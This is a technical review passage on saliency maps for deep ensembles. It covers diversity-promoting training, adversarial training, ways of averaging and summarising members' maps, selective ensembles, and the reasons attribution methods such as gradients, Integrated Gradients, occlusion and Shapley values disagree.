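If members' maps differ because the members rely on different features, the members should also disagree more about an image's label when their maps for it are less similar. In *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023) measured the cosine similarity of the members' Grad-CAM maps for each image and counted how many members agreed with the ensemble's prediction. Higher similarity usually went with more agreement in ensembles trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

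This correlation does not show that the maps explain the disagreement, because ambiguous images could make both the maps and the predictions vary. Part of the correlation would also be automatic if each map explained the class its own member predicted.

Dereka and colleagues then trained the members together and penalised them for having similar maps. Their method, Saliency-Diversified Deep Ensembles (SDDE), uses the loss

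$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}^{(k)} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j<k}\cos\big(S_j, S_k\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of members, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}^{(k)}$ is the usual classification loss of member $k$, $S_k$ is its Grad-CAM map and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Ensembles of five networks trained this way had less similar saliency maps than ordinary ensembles and ensembles made diverse by three other methods. Accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10 it was 96.08 per cent, compared with 96.07 for an ordinary ensemble, and on CIFAR-100 it was 81.33 compared with 80.95, a difference within the variation between repeated runs. The individual members were also about as accurate as before, so training can make the maps less similar with little or no loss of accuracy.

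The members' predictions did not become clearly more diverse. The paper's measure of how strongly their predictions correlate went from 58.85 to 59.29 on CIFAR-10 and from 62.90 to 61.43 on CIFAR-100, again within the variation between runs. If different maps meant that the members used different evidence, we would expect a clearer increase in diversity.

Dereka and colleagues nevertheless interpret the maps as showing that members use different parts of the image. The penalty may instead have changed the Grad-CAM maps more than it changed the evidence behind the predictions. Covering the highlighted regions and recording each member's response would help decide between these explanations.

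SDDE did change how the ensembles handled unfamiliar images. The researchers tested how well ensembles could tell these images from the kind they were trained on, using a score where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. For images very different from the training data, SDDE scored 94.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.55 for an ordinary ensemble. On ImageNet, the scores were 85.98 and 82.72. This combination of results fits the explanation based on unexplored directions, because members that behave alike on familiar images but differently on others would produce it.

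### Training methods that stabilise maps

Training can also make maps more stable. The best-studied method is adversarial training, which at each step searches for the small change to the image that raises the loss most, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly.

In the two-pixel example, if each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$, the output can change by up to $\epsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, so adversarial training favours weights with a small sum of absolute values. That sum is 1.2 for $(-0.1, 1.1)$, but it is 1 for $(0.8, 0.2)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and every other pair of non-negative weights that adds up to 1. Adversarial training therefore removes the opposite signs but leaves a range of possible maps.

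Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied the combination with weight decay in two-layer ReLU networks. They proved a limit theorem for a training objective closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and both penalties shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that has the lowest possible error and, among all such classifiers, minimises

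$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The first term is the sum of the absolute gradient values, averaged over the data distribution $\mu$. The second measures the complexity of the function, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the two penalties. For a linear network, the expression becomes $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$. In the two-pixel example, the second term breaks the tie and selects $(0.5, 0.5)$.

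The theorem does not cover that example, because it assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input region. It also does not guarantee that only one classifier minimises the expression, so separate training runs could still end with different maps. Lunk and colleagues set out to explain why adversarially trained networks have sparse maps, not to determine whether those maps agree across networks.

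Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After an early layer, they blurred each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixed the blurred maps and added the result to the original maps. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when one pixel has the entire score. They also measured relative output stability, which divides the relative change in a saliency map by the change in the logits, so lower values mean more stable maps. The table gives their results for input gradients.

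| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 |
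| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial with smoothing | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less sensitive to noise added to the image. Smoothing reduced this sensitivity further. But accuracy dropped substantially, especially on Imagenette, where it fell by almost 30 percentage points with both techniques.

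Bhusal and colleagues conclude from the higher values in the last column that adversarial training makes maps less stable relative to the output, and that smoothing partly reverses this. Some of the increase may come from the measure itself. Adversarial training makes the logits change less, which shrinks the denominator. Sparse maps also have many scores near zero, where a tiny change is relatively large.

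A more serious limitation for explanation uncertainty is that they compared one network's maps for slightly different images, not the maps of separately trained networks for one image. Maps can be completely stable under changes to the image and still differ greatly between networks. The gradient map of a linear network is the same for every image, so noise in the image cannot change it, yet the two linear networks at the start of this section had very different maps. Finding out whether adversarial training or smoothing also reduces the variation between members would require training several networks with each method and comparing their corrected SNRs.

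Srinivas and Fleuret added score matching to training, which pushes the gradients of a class's logit towards the directions in which images of that class become more common. This constrains the shared function that the classification loss leaves free. On CIFAR-100, the gradient maps of a ResNet18 became more structured, while accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that this structure reflects what the network has learned about the distribution of images, which may differ from what it uses to tell the classes apart.

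## How can the maps of an ensemble be combined, and what does averaging hide?

The simplest way to combine an ensemble's saliency maps is to average them. For some methods, the mean map is exactly the map of the ensemble's averaged output, and averaging also reduces training noise. But a pixel can have the same mean score whether every member gave it a moderate score or a few members gave it a very high one.

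### When the mean map explains the ensemble

Suppose an ensemble has members $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and its output is their average. The mean map explains this output if

$$S\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m} f_m,\; x\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m} S(f_m, x).$$

Bykov and colleagues proved that this holds for any distribution of weights if the saliency method is linear and depends only on the function the network computes. A method is linear if its map for a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their individual maps.

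Their theorem covers input gradients, Integrated Gradients, and LRP-0 for ReLU networks. LRP-0 is the most basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation and multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. For gradients, the theorem holds because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. The equality still holds after multiplying by pixel values, as in LRP-0, or integrating along a path from a shared baseline, as in Integrated Gradients. It can fail only at inputs where a ReLU switches on or off and the gradient is undefined, and a randomly drawn image has probability zero of being one of them.

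The theorem saves memory because a program can compute the mean map by loading one network at a time. Differentiating the averaged output directly would require it to hold every network and its intermediate values at once.

The same reasoning applies to occlusion, because the average of differences equals the difference of the averages. It also applies to exact Shapley values, and to SmoothGrad if every member receives the same noisy copies of the image. It does not apply to every form of LRP. In their experiments, Bykov and colleagues mostly used LRP-ε, which adds a small constant to the denominators when it divides up the score. LRP-ε maps depend on each network's internal steps, so the theorem does not guarantee that their average explains the averaged output.

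### Absolute values, ReLU and rescaling

Many programs modify each map before averaging, and the result then usually differs from the gradient of the averaged network. The two linear networks in the two-pixel example have the gradient maps $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(-0.1, 1.1)$. The averaged network has the gradient $(0.35, 0.65)$, but the average of the absolute values is $(0.45, 0.65)$. If two members had gradients of 1 and −1 at a pixel, their averaged output would not respond to that pixel, yet the mean absolute gradient would be 1.

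*Ensemble learning with 3D convolutional neural networks for connectome-based prediction* (2018) computed absolute gradients for each network's prediction from brain scans, kept the largest across the input channels and then averaged the maps across networks. The result shows how strongly a typical member responds to each location, which can be useful, but not how the averaged prediction responds. Averaging absolute values also fails to remove noise, because the average absolute value of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ converges to about $0.8\sigma$ instead of zero. Averaging the signed maps first and taking absolute values afterwards would explain the averaged output.

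The final ReLU in Grad-CAM causes a similar problem. Let $G_m$ be the map of member $m$ before this step. If we treat the ensemble as one network whose score is the average logit, its Grad-CAM map before the ReLU is the average of the $G_m$. If two members have values of 3 and −5 in some cell, the average is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Averaging the members' maps after the ReLU instead gives (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so the combined map highlights a region that counts against the class in the averaged score.

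*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps from a single member and states that they do not explain the ensemble. *Landmark-Aware and Part-based Ensemble Transfer Learning Network for Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) instead takes the union of five members' heatmaps. A union can include a region that only one of the five networks highlighted, even if it counted as evidence against the expression in the others.

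Rescaling maps before averaging them changes how much each member counts. Suppose two members have the maps $(10, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$. The maps average to $(5.5, 1)$. If we first divide each map by its highest score, the average becomes $(0.75, 0.5)$, and the second pixel looks two-thirds as important as the first rather than less than a fifth as important. The rescaled average explains an ensemble that gives the second member five times the weight of the first, and these weights would change from image to image.

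When the equality fails, one can still explain the ensemble's output directly. Re Depaolini and Hasson did this by masking patches of the image, which requires only the ensemble's outputs, so it works however the members are combined. They also tried LIME as a substitute. Its simple models accounted for about 60 to 70 per cent of the variance in the ensemble's outputs, but their maps correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with the masking maps.

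### Averaged logits and averaged probabilities

The mean of the members' logit maps explains their average logit. Most deep ensembles average probabilities instead, as Dereka and colleagues note that the original method does. The average probability and the average logit can have very different maps.

Take a classifier with two classes. Let $p_m$ be member $m$'s probability for the class of interest, and $d_m$ its logit for that class minus its logit for the other. The gradient of the averaged probability is

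$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_m p_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)\,\frac{\partial d_m}{\partial x}.$$

The factor $p_m(1-p_m)$, which makes a single network's probability map fade when the network is confident, here reduces the weight of the confident members. If four members are at 0.999, a fifth is at 0.5, and their logit gradients are equally strong, the fifth contributes 98 per cent of the total weight. The map is correct, because a tiny change to the image would affect the averaged probability almost entirely through that member, but it gives very little information about why the ensemble favours the class.

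Integrated Gradients reduces this problem. Each member's scores add up to the change in its predicted probability between the baseline and the image, so a confident member contributes fully to the average unless it was already confident about the baseline.

Averaging logits also gives a different prediction from averaging probabilities. If two members have logit differences of 10 and −2, their probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.12, which average 0.56. Averaging the logits gives a difference of 4 and a probability of 0.98. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) gives a similar example in which averaging the logits makes the prediction much more certain.

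Neither averaging probabilities nor averaging logits is always more accurate. In that study, which averaged over altered copies of an image, averaging probabilities seemed to perform somewhat better. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), which combined audio and video networks, averaging logits was the most accurate at every ensemble size from two to eight. Calibrating the networks before averaging their probabilities reduced the gap but did not close it. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) studies a family of generalised means that also includes intermediate options. Order 1 is the ordinary average of probabilities, and order 0, after rescaling, is equivalent to averaging logits.

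A report that includes a mean map should state which output the map explains. *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Networks models for pediatric pneumonia diagnosis* (2020) removed the softmax from each network before computing heatmaps of chest X-rays, then reported the mean heatmap and the standard deviation at each pixel. Removing the softmax avoids the problem of probability gradients shrinking toward zero. But if the diagnosis comes from averaged probabilities, the mean heatmap explains the pre-softmax score rather than the diagnosis itself.

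### How many networks to average

Because the noise in a mean map shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the SNR of the mean of $n$ maps is

$$\mathrm{SNR}_n = \sqrt{n}\;\mathrm{SNR}_1.$$

For the input gradients of ResNet18 on Imagenette, Woerl and colleagues measured a single-map SNR of 0.59. Averaging the maps of 30 networks raises it to $0.59 \times \sqrt{30}$, or about 3.2, and reaching an SNR of 3 takes $(3/0.59)^2$, or about 26, networks. Doubling the SNR requires four times as many networks.

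These figures are slightly optimistic because the measured SNR includes the small-sample bias. After correction, the SNR of a single map is about 0.55, and reaching an SNR of 3 takes 30 networks. The table gives the same calculation for other methods, using Woerl and colleagues' averages for ResNet18 on Imagenette.

| Saliency method | Measured single-map SNR | Networks needed for an SNR of 3 | Networks needed after correction |
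|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 61 | 82 |
| Input gradient | 0.589 | 26 | 30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 19 | 21 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 10 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.363 | 2 | 2 |

If two teams each trained enough networks to reach an SNR of 3, their mean maps would typically have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Some images have a much lower SNR than average and would need larger ensembles to reach that level.

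A high SNR for the whole map does not guarantee the order of any two pixels. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied this problem for the ranking of features in tabular data. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two features' average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across networks, their formula for the necessary number of networks is

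$$n = \Big\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \Big\rceil.$$

The constant is $1.645^2$, which corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of ranking the two features in the wrong order if the differences are normally distributed. By this formula, 11 networks are enough when $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, but 271 are needed when it is a tenth of $\sigma$. If the features are interchangeable, like two pixels that always match, $\Delta$ is zero and adding networks cannot establish an order. Caraker and colleagues conclude that an averaged ranking should report a tie in that case.

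Averaging removes only the noise from training randomness. Woerl and colleagues warn that the effects of the architecture, the training settings and the saliency method's own limits remain. If every network relies on a misleading feature of the dataset, the mean map will show that feature more clearly. If input gradients miss a feature because the networks' output no longer changes with it, that feature will be missing from all 30 maps.

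A mean map may also match no member's map, as in the earlier four-pixel example. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) gives a real example, in which an averaged explanation, a list of important genes, was not the explanation of any fitted model. This matters less when the ensemble itself is deployed and the equality holds, because the mean map then explains the system that people use.

### Percentile maps

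Percentile maps show some of what averaging hides. Bykov and colleagues sort the members' scores at each pixel and take a low or high percentile. They call the 5th percentile the intersection, because it is positive only where nearly all the maps are positive. They call the 95th percentile the union, because a pixel can score highly there even if only a small share of the maps score it highly.

Their third summary, UAI+, shows how often a pixel has a clearly positive score. It divides all the maps by the highest score in any of them, then counts the share of maps in which the pixel exceeds 0.05. (The printed formula gives the share below the threshold, but the figures show the most important pixels with the highest values, so they evidently plot the share above it.)

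Suppose 100 members each score three pixels. Every member gives the first pixel 0.5. Half the members give the second pixel 1 and the rest give it 0. Ten members give the third pixel 5 and the rest give it 0.

| Pixel | Mean | Standard deviation | Intersection | Union | UAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Third | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 | 10% |

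The mean map gives all three pixels the same value. The intersection gives the highest value to the pixel on which all members agree, and the union gives it to the pixel that is very important to a few members.

UAI+ is sensitive to outliers because its threshold depends on the highest score. If four members each gave a fourth pixel a score of 12.5, the threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.625, and the first pixel's share would fall from 100 per cent to zero even though its scores had not changed. The fourth pixel would be missing from the union because fewer than 5 per cent of the members would have given it a positive score.

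If the scores at a pixel follow a normal distribution, the intersection is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations and the union is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the percentile maps add no information to the mean and standard deviation maps. They do add information when the distribution is skewed or has several peaks, as in the table. The union of pure noise is positive everywhere and brightest where the noise is strongest, so a bright pixel in a union map may reflect disagreement rather than evidence.

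Percentile maps need more ensemble members than a mean map does. With five networks, the 5th percentile is close to the lowest score at each pixel. Bykov and colleagues found 100 samples sufficient for a stable result.

Requiring broad agreement can remove features that matter to a particular group of models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* kept only the genes that at least 70 per cent of its models selected. Boosted trees on their own retained 13 of the 16 genes characteristic of one setting of the penalty on model complexity, and a series of fits with different penalties retained both genes characteristic of another setting. When the study pooled these models with deep networks, the consensus list retained six of the 16 genes and neither of the other two.

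The intersection is more useful for checking whether a network persistently relies on a suspicious feature. Bykov and colleagues tested a VGG16 network trained on Pascal VOC 2007, in which many horse photographs carry a photographer's watermark. The watermark remained prominent in the 5th-percentile map for "horse". The samples came from MC dropout, so this result shows that the reliance persists when parts of one network are switched off, but not that 95 per cent of retrained networks would learn it.

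### Grouping the maps

Like the mean and deviation maps, percentile maps cannot show which pixels score highly together. Clustering can. Bykov and colleagues use SpRAy, a method that other researchers developed to find patterns in one network's maps of many images, and apply it to many maps of a single image. It has four steps:

1. Rescale the maps and shrink them by averaging neighbouring pixels.
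2. Link each map to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links to choose the number of groups. Each completely separate group produces an eigenvalue of zero, so a jump after several values near zero suggests how many groups there are.
4. Assign the maps to groups and average the maps within each one.

Grouping the maps gives a mean map for each group and the share of maps in it. For a picture of trousers from Fashion-MNIST, the gradient maps of a small network with dropout formed seven groups, which highlighted different parts of the image.

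Bykov and colleagues present the groups as a way to explore the variation and do not assume that each is a distinct strategy of the network. This caution is justified because clustering can also split maps that vary continuously into groups. One test is to cluster the maps from a second set of networks and see whether similar groups appear. An ensemble of five is too small for clustering, so a table of pairwise similarities is more informative.

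### Which summary finds the object?

Bykov and colleagues compared the summaries by how well they located the object in an image. They placed handwritten digits on random photographs from CIFAR-10, so only the digit was related to the label. They trained 100 small convolutional networks (LeNets) and computed LRP-ε maps for 10,000 test images.

They used two measures of localisation. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel $i$ from the object scores higher than a randomly chosen pixel $j$ from the background, with ties counting half:

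$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(R_i > R_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(R_i = R_j).$$

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all positive scores that lies on the object $O$:

$$\mathrm{MA} = \frac{\sum_{i\in O}\max(R_i,0)}{\sum_{i}\max(R_i,0)}.$$

| Summary of 100 networks | AUC | Relevance mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Intersection (5th percentile) | 0.16 | 1.00 |
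| Union (95th percentile) | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| UAI+ | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The average map thus does no better than random scores on AUC, yet 94 per cent of its positive score is on the digit. This is possible because AUC takes account of negative scores, which relevance mass accuracy ignores. Suppose the background scores are zero, half the digit's pixels have positive scores and half have negative ones. The AUC is then 0.5, but the relevance mass accuracy is 1. If only 16 per cent of the digit's pixels have positive scores and the rest have negative ones, the AUC falls to 0.16 and the relevance mass accuracy is still 1.

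The intersection's AUC of 0.16 means that most of the digit scores below the background. Bykov and colleagues read this low AUC as a sign that the intersection fails to cover the digit, but a map that left most of the digit blank would have an AUC near 0.5. The likely reason for the lower value is that the members' scores vary much more on the digit than around it, so the 5th percentile is strongly negative on the digit and the 95th is strongly positive. The AUCs of the intersection and union sum to 1.04, which fits this explanation because the AUCs of a map and its exact negative always sum to 1.

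The union's AUC may therefore be high mainly because the networks' scores vary most on the digit. A deviation map might do about as well, but the comparison did not include one. Relevance mass has the opposite weakness, because a map with a single positive pixel on the digit gets a perfect score. The intersection is useful for finding a few reliable pixels, and the union for missing as little as possible.

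The second test used 22,302 image patches of lung tissue from 200 cases, and pathologists had marked the malignant cells. Bykov and colleagues trained one VGG-16 with dropout to detect cancer, and it reached 87 per cent accuracy. They then sampled maps from it using MC dropout. The baseline was the same network's map with dropout switched off.

| Summary | AUC |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6534 |
| Average | 0.6635 |
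| 1st percentile | 0.5960 |
| 5th percentile | 0.6138 |
| 25th percentile | 0.6536 |
| 50th percentile | 0.6818 |
| 75th percentile | 0.7026 |
| 95th percentile | 0.7179 |
| 99th percentile | 0.7201 |

The AUC rises steadily with the percentile, but the 99th percentile improves on the baseline by only 0.067, while the standard deviation between images is about 0.17. The summaries were not compared image by image, so it is unclear how consistently the union does better. For this test, Bykov and colleagues did not report relevance mass, the measure on which the union did worst with the digits. They suggest using high percentiles for screening, where missing a small tumour could do serious harm, and low percentiles to direct pathologists to the most reliable regions first. They did not test either use with pathologists.

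Averaging can improve localisation in other settings. *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models* (2021) combined the maps of 85 classifiers for photographs of birds. With both LIME and SmoothGrad, the consensus map matched the bird's outline better than any single network's map. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) builds predictions directly from the maps, and combining ten networks largely evened out their individual errors.

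All of these tests assume that a good map highlights the object. This assumption is reasonable for digits on random backgrounds, where nothing else predicts the label. It is less certain for tissue or birds, because a network could correctly use the surroundings.

### Selective ensembles

An ensemble can decline to make a prediction when its members do not agree clearly enough, instead of combining the maps for every image. Black and colleagues call this a selective ensemble. They also proved that classifiers can predict identical labels and still have almost arbitrary gradients.

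Each member votes for a class. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of votes for the two most popular classes. A two-sided binomial test computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as $n_A$ to $n_B$ if both classes were equally popular among all the networks that the training procedure could produce. If this probability is at most a chosen level $\alpha$, the ensemble returns the winning class; otherwise it abstains.

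With $\alpha = 0.05$, five members always abstain, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$. Ten members return a prediction if they split 9 to 1, but abstain if they split 8 to 2. If 20 members split their votes between two classes, the winner needs at least 15.

The procedure guarantees that the ensemble returns a class other than the most popular one with probability at most $\alpha$. The most popular class is the one that networks from this training procedure predict most often, and it may be wrong. If two such ensembles each abstain on a share $\beta$ of images, they differ on at most a share $2(\alpha+\beta)$ of all images, including those on which only one abstains.

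Black and colleagues trained 200 networks for each image dataset and drew ten ensembles of each size from them. The table shows their results for networks that differed in random seed.

| Dataset | Members | Abstention rate | Accuracy, counting abstentions as errors | Accuracy of an ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 5.9% | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15 | 4.2% | 89.7% | 92.0% |
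| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 3.6% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| Colorectal tissue | 10 | 3.2% | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| Colorectal tissue | 15 | 2.3% | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Colorectal tissue | 20 | 1.9% | 92.1% | 92.8% |

When two selective ensembles both made a prediction, they never disagreed on a test image. Ordinary ensembles of 20 networks still showed some disagreement on 2.6 per cent of the Fashion-MNIST images and 1.0 per cent of the tissue images.

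To test the effect on saliency maps, Black and colleagues averaged the members' gradient maps for the majority class and compared the mean maps of different ensembles. Averaging alone about doubled the agreement on their main measures. Abstaining noticeably increased agreement further only when ensembles abstained often, as on a small dataset of German credit applications, where ensembles of ten abstained on 29 per cent of cases. Nearly all the gain in map consistency on the image datasets therefore came from averaging.

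Black and colleagues describe the similarity as rising linearly with the number of members, but this cannot continue, since similarity has a maximum of 1. If two single maps have a typical cosine of $c$, the square-root law predicts that the means of two separate groups of $n$ maps have a cosine of

$$\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}.$$

For $c = 0.25$, this gives 0.63 with five members, 0.77 with ten and 0.87 with 20, so most of the gain comes early.

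The mean map explains the members' average score for the winning class, not the vote's decision to return that class or abstain. The vote has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to an image usually leaves the majority unchanged.

A more basic limitation is that the test measures agreement on labels, and members can agree on a label while their maps differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) addresses this for tabular data with a score that averages the agreement between every pair of models' explanations. It recommends reporting an explanation when the score is above 0.7 and treating no single explanation as definitive when it is below 0.5. In one example, all five models predicted that a criminal defendant was at high risk of reoffending, but their explanations had an agreement score of only 0.38. A selective ensemble would still return that prediction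 if enough of its members voted for it. An image ensemble could withhold its mean map when a similar score is low, but it would need its own thresholds because the typical similarity between maps depends on the saliency method and the resolution.

Training enough networks for a stable mean map takes a lot of computation, and some researchers have looked for ways to get consistent explanations with less. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 small networks on each of five financial datasets. They enlarged ensembles by adding random noise to the weights of trained networks, or by taking extra networks from low-loss paths between pairs of trained ones. For the same number of trained networks, combining the two techniques improved the agreement between ensembles' explanations by up to five times compared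 with ordinary averaging. But they did not test whether these explanations matched the average over many separately trained networks. Noise in the weights also smooths the function the ensemble computes, so part of the gain may come from explaining a smoother classifier.

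## Why do different saliency methods disagree about the same network?

Saliency methods disagree about the same network mainly because they measure different things. An input gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a pixel, while occlusion measures how it responds when the pixel is masked. Two methods can therefore produce different maps without either map being wrong.

### Four correct maps of one function

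Suppose a network takes two pixels and computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min\big(1,\; x_1+\tfrac12 x_2\big).$$

For the image $(1,1)$ the sum is 1.5, so the output is at its limit of 1. The table gives the scores from four methods, with a black image, $(0,0)$, as the baseline.

| Method | What it measures | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Effect of a tiny change | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Effect accumulated on the way from black | 2/3 | 1/3 |
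| Occlusion | Drop when this pixel alone turns black | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Average effect over both orders of adding the pixels | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Suppose a network adds the values of two pixels, 1 and 0.5, and caps its output at 1. A tiny change to either pixel leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are zero. On a straight path from a black image to this input, the output rises for the first two-thirds of the way and then stays flat. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the output to 0.5, but blacking out only the second leaves it at 1.

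The occlusion scores add up to only 1/2, although blacking out both pixels would lower the output by 1. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same problem for faces, where covering an eye or the mouth alone may barely change a prediction but covering both may change it substantially. Occlusion scores can also add up to more than the total change in output. For the function $x_1x_2$, removing either pixel lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores add up to 2. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each pixel 1/2.

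*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) generalises this point. It separates the effect each input has on its own from the effects inputs have together, and shows that fourteen methods differ in how they divide these effects among the inputs. A linear network has no joint effects to divide, and Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value agree if they use the same baseline.

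A method's settings matter too. If occlusion turns a pixel grey (0.5) instead of black, both its scores in the table become zero. *SAM* (2020) found that many methods are highly sensitive to their common settings.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to five choices: what counts as an absent feature, which reference image to use, which path to follow from that image, which altered images to try, and which quantity to conserve when working backwards through the network. They conclude that a disagreement is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

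We can learn about a network from a disagreement between saliency methods if we know what each method computes, because two methods that shared every design choice would usually produce the same map. In the example, a zero gradient beside a positive Integrated Gradients score shows that the network's output has saturated.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues named the debate in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most said two methods disagreed if their top features were different, were in a different order or had opposite signs, and 24 thought that the scores were not comparable across methods.

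Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the overlap between two explanations' top-k features. Rank agreement counts only shared features with the same rank, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, apply to any set of features the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

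They then compared six methods on tabular data, text and images. One dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features, and the main comparison used the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven features share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and random sets would average 0.71. Feature agreement on this dataset was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, largely because there were so few features to choose from.

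On the same data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The formulas can explain this pattern. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the feature's distance from a baseline, while gradients and SmoothGrad do neither.

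Krishna and colleagues compared saliency methods on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a linear model to masked inputs, had a rank correlation of 0.898 when they scored whole segments of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on the size of the scored units. This may be true, but the two pairs also differ in how similar their methods are. LIME and KernelSHAP have similar formulas, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad differ in whether they multiply by the input. Averaging the gradient-based maps over the same segments would separate the effect of unit size from the effect of the methods.

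Two methods that both mask the image can also disagree, as LIME and patch masking did for Re Depaolini and Hasson's ensemble. Patch masking set square patches of three sizes to zero, while LIME filled irregular segments with the image's average colour, so the two methods tested different changes to the image.

Practitioners have no settled way of choosing between conflicting maps. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 86 per cent of responses about resolving disagreements were ones in which participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

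### Does the ranking of networks depend on the method?

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that saliency methods also disagree about which networks have stable maps. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and each reached an AUC above 0.99, where 1 means perfect separation of the classes. They trained only the final layer for the first ten epochs (passes through the training data) and the whole network for the next ten.

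In this comparison, "stability" means how little each network's maps change between epoch 8 and epoch 19 of one training run. It does not describe how maps vary between separately trained members of an ensemble.

The maps came from two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights every cell of a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ computes the weights from higher-order derivatives. Elangovan and Ting marked the cells that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the IoU of the early and late areas. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

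The table shows the IoU for two of the networks. The row of equal-weight averages is a recalculation from the class figures.

| Class | Weight | LayerCAM: DenseNet201 | LayerCAM: InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++: InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
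| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |
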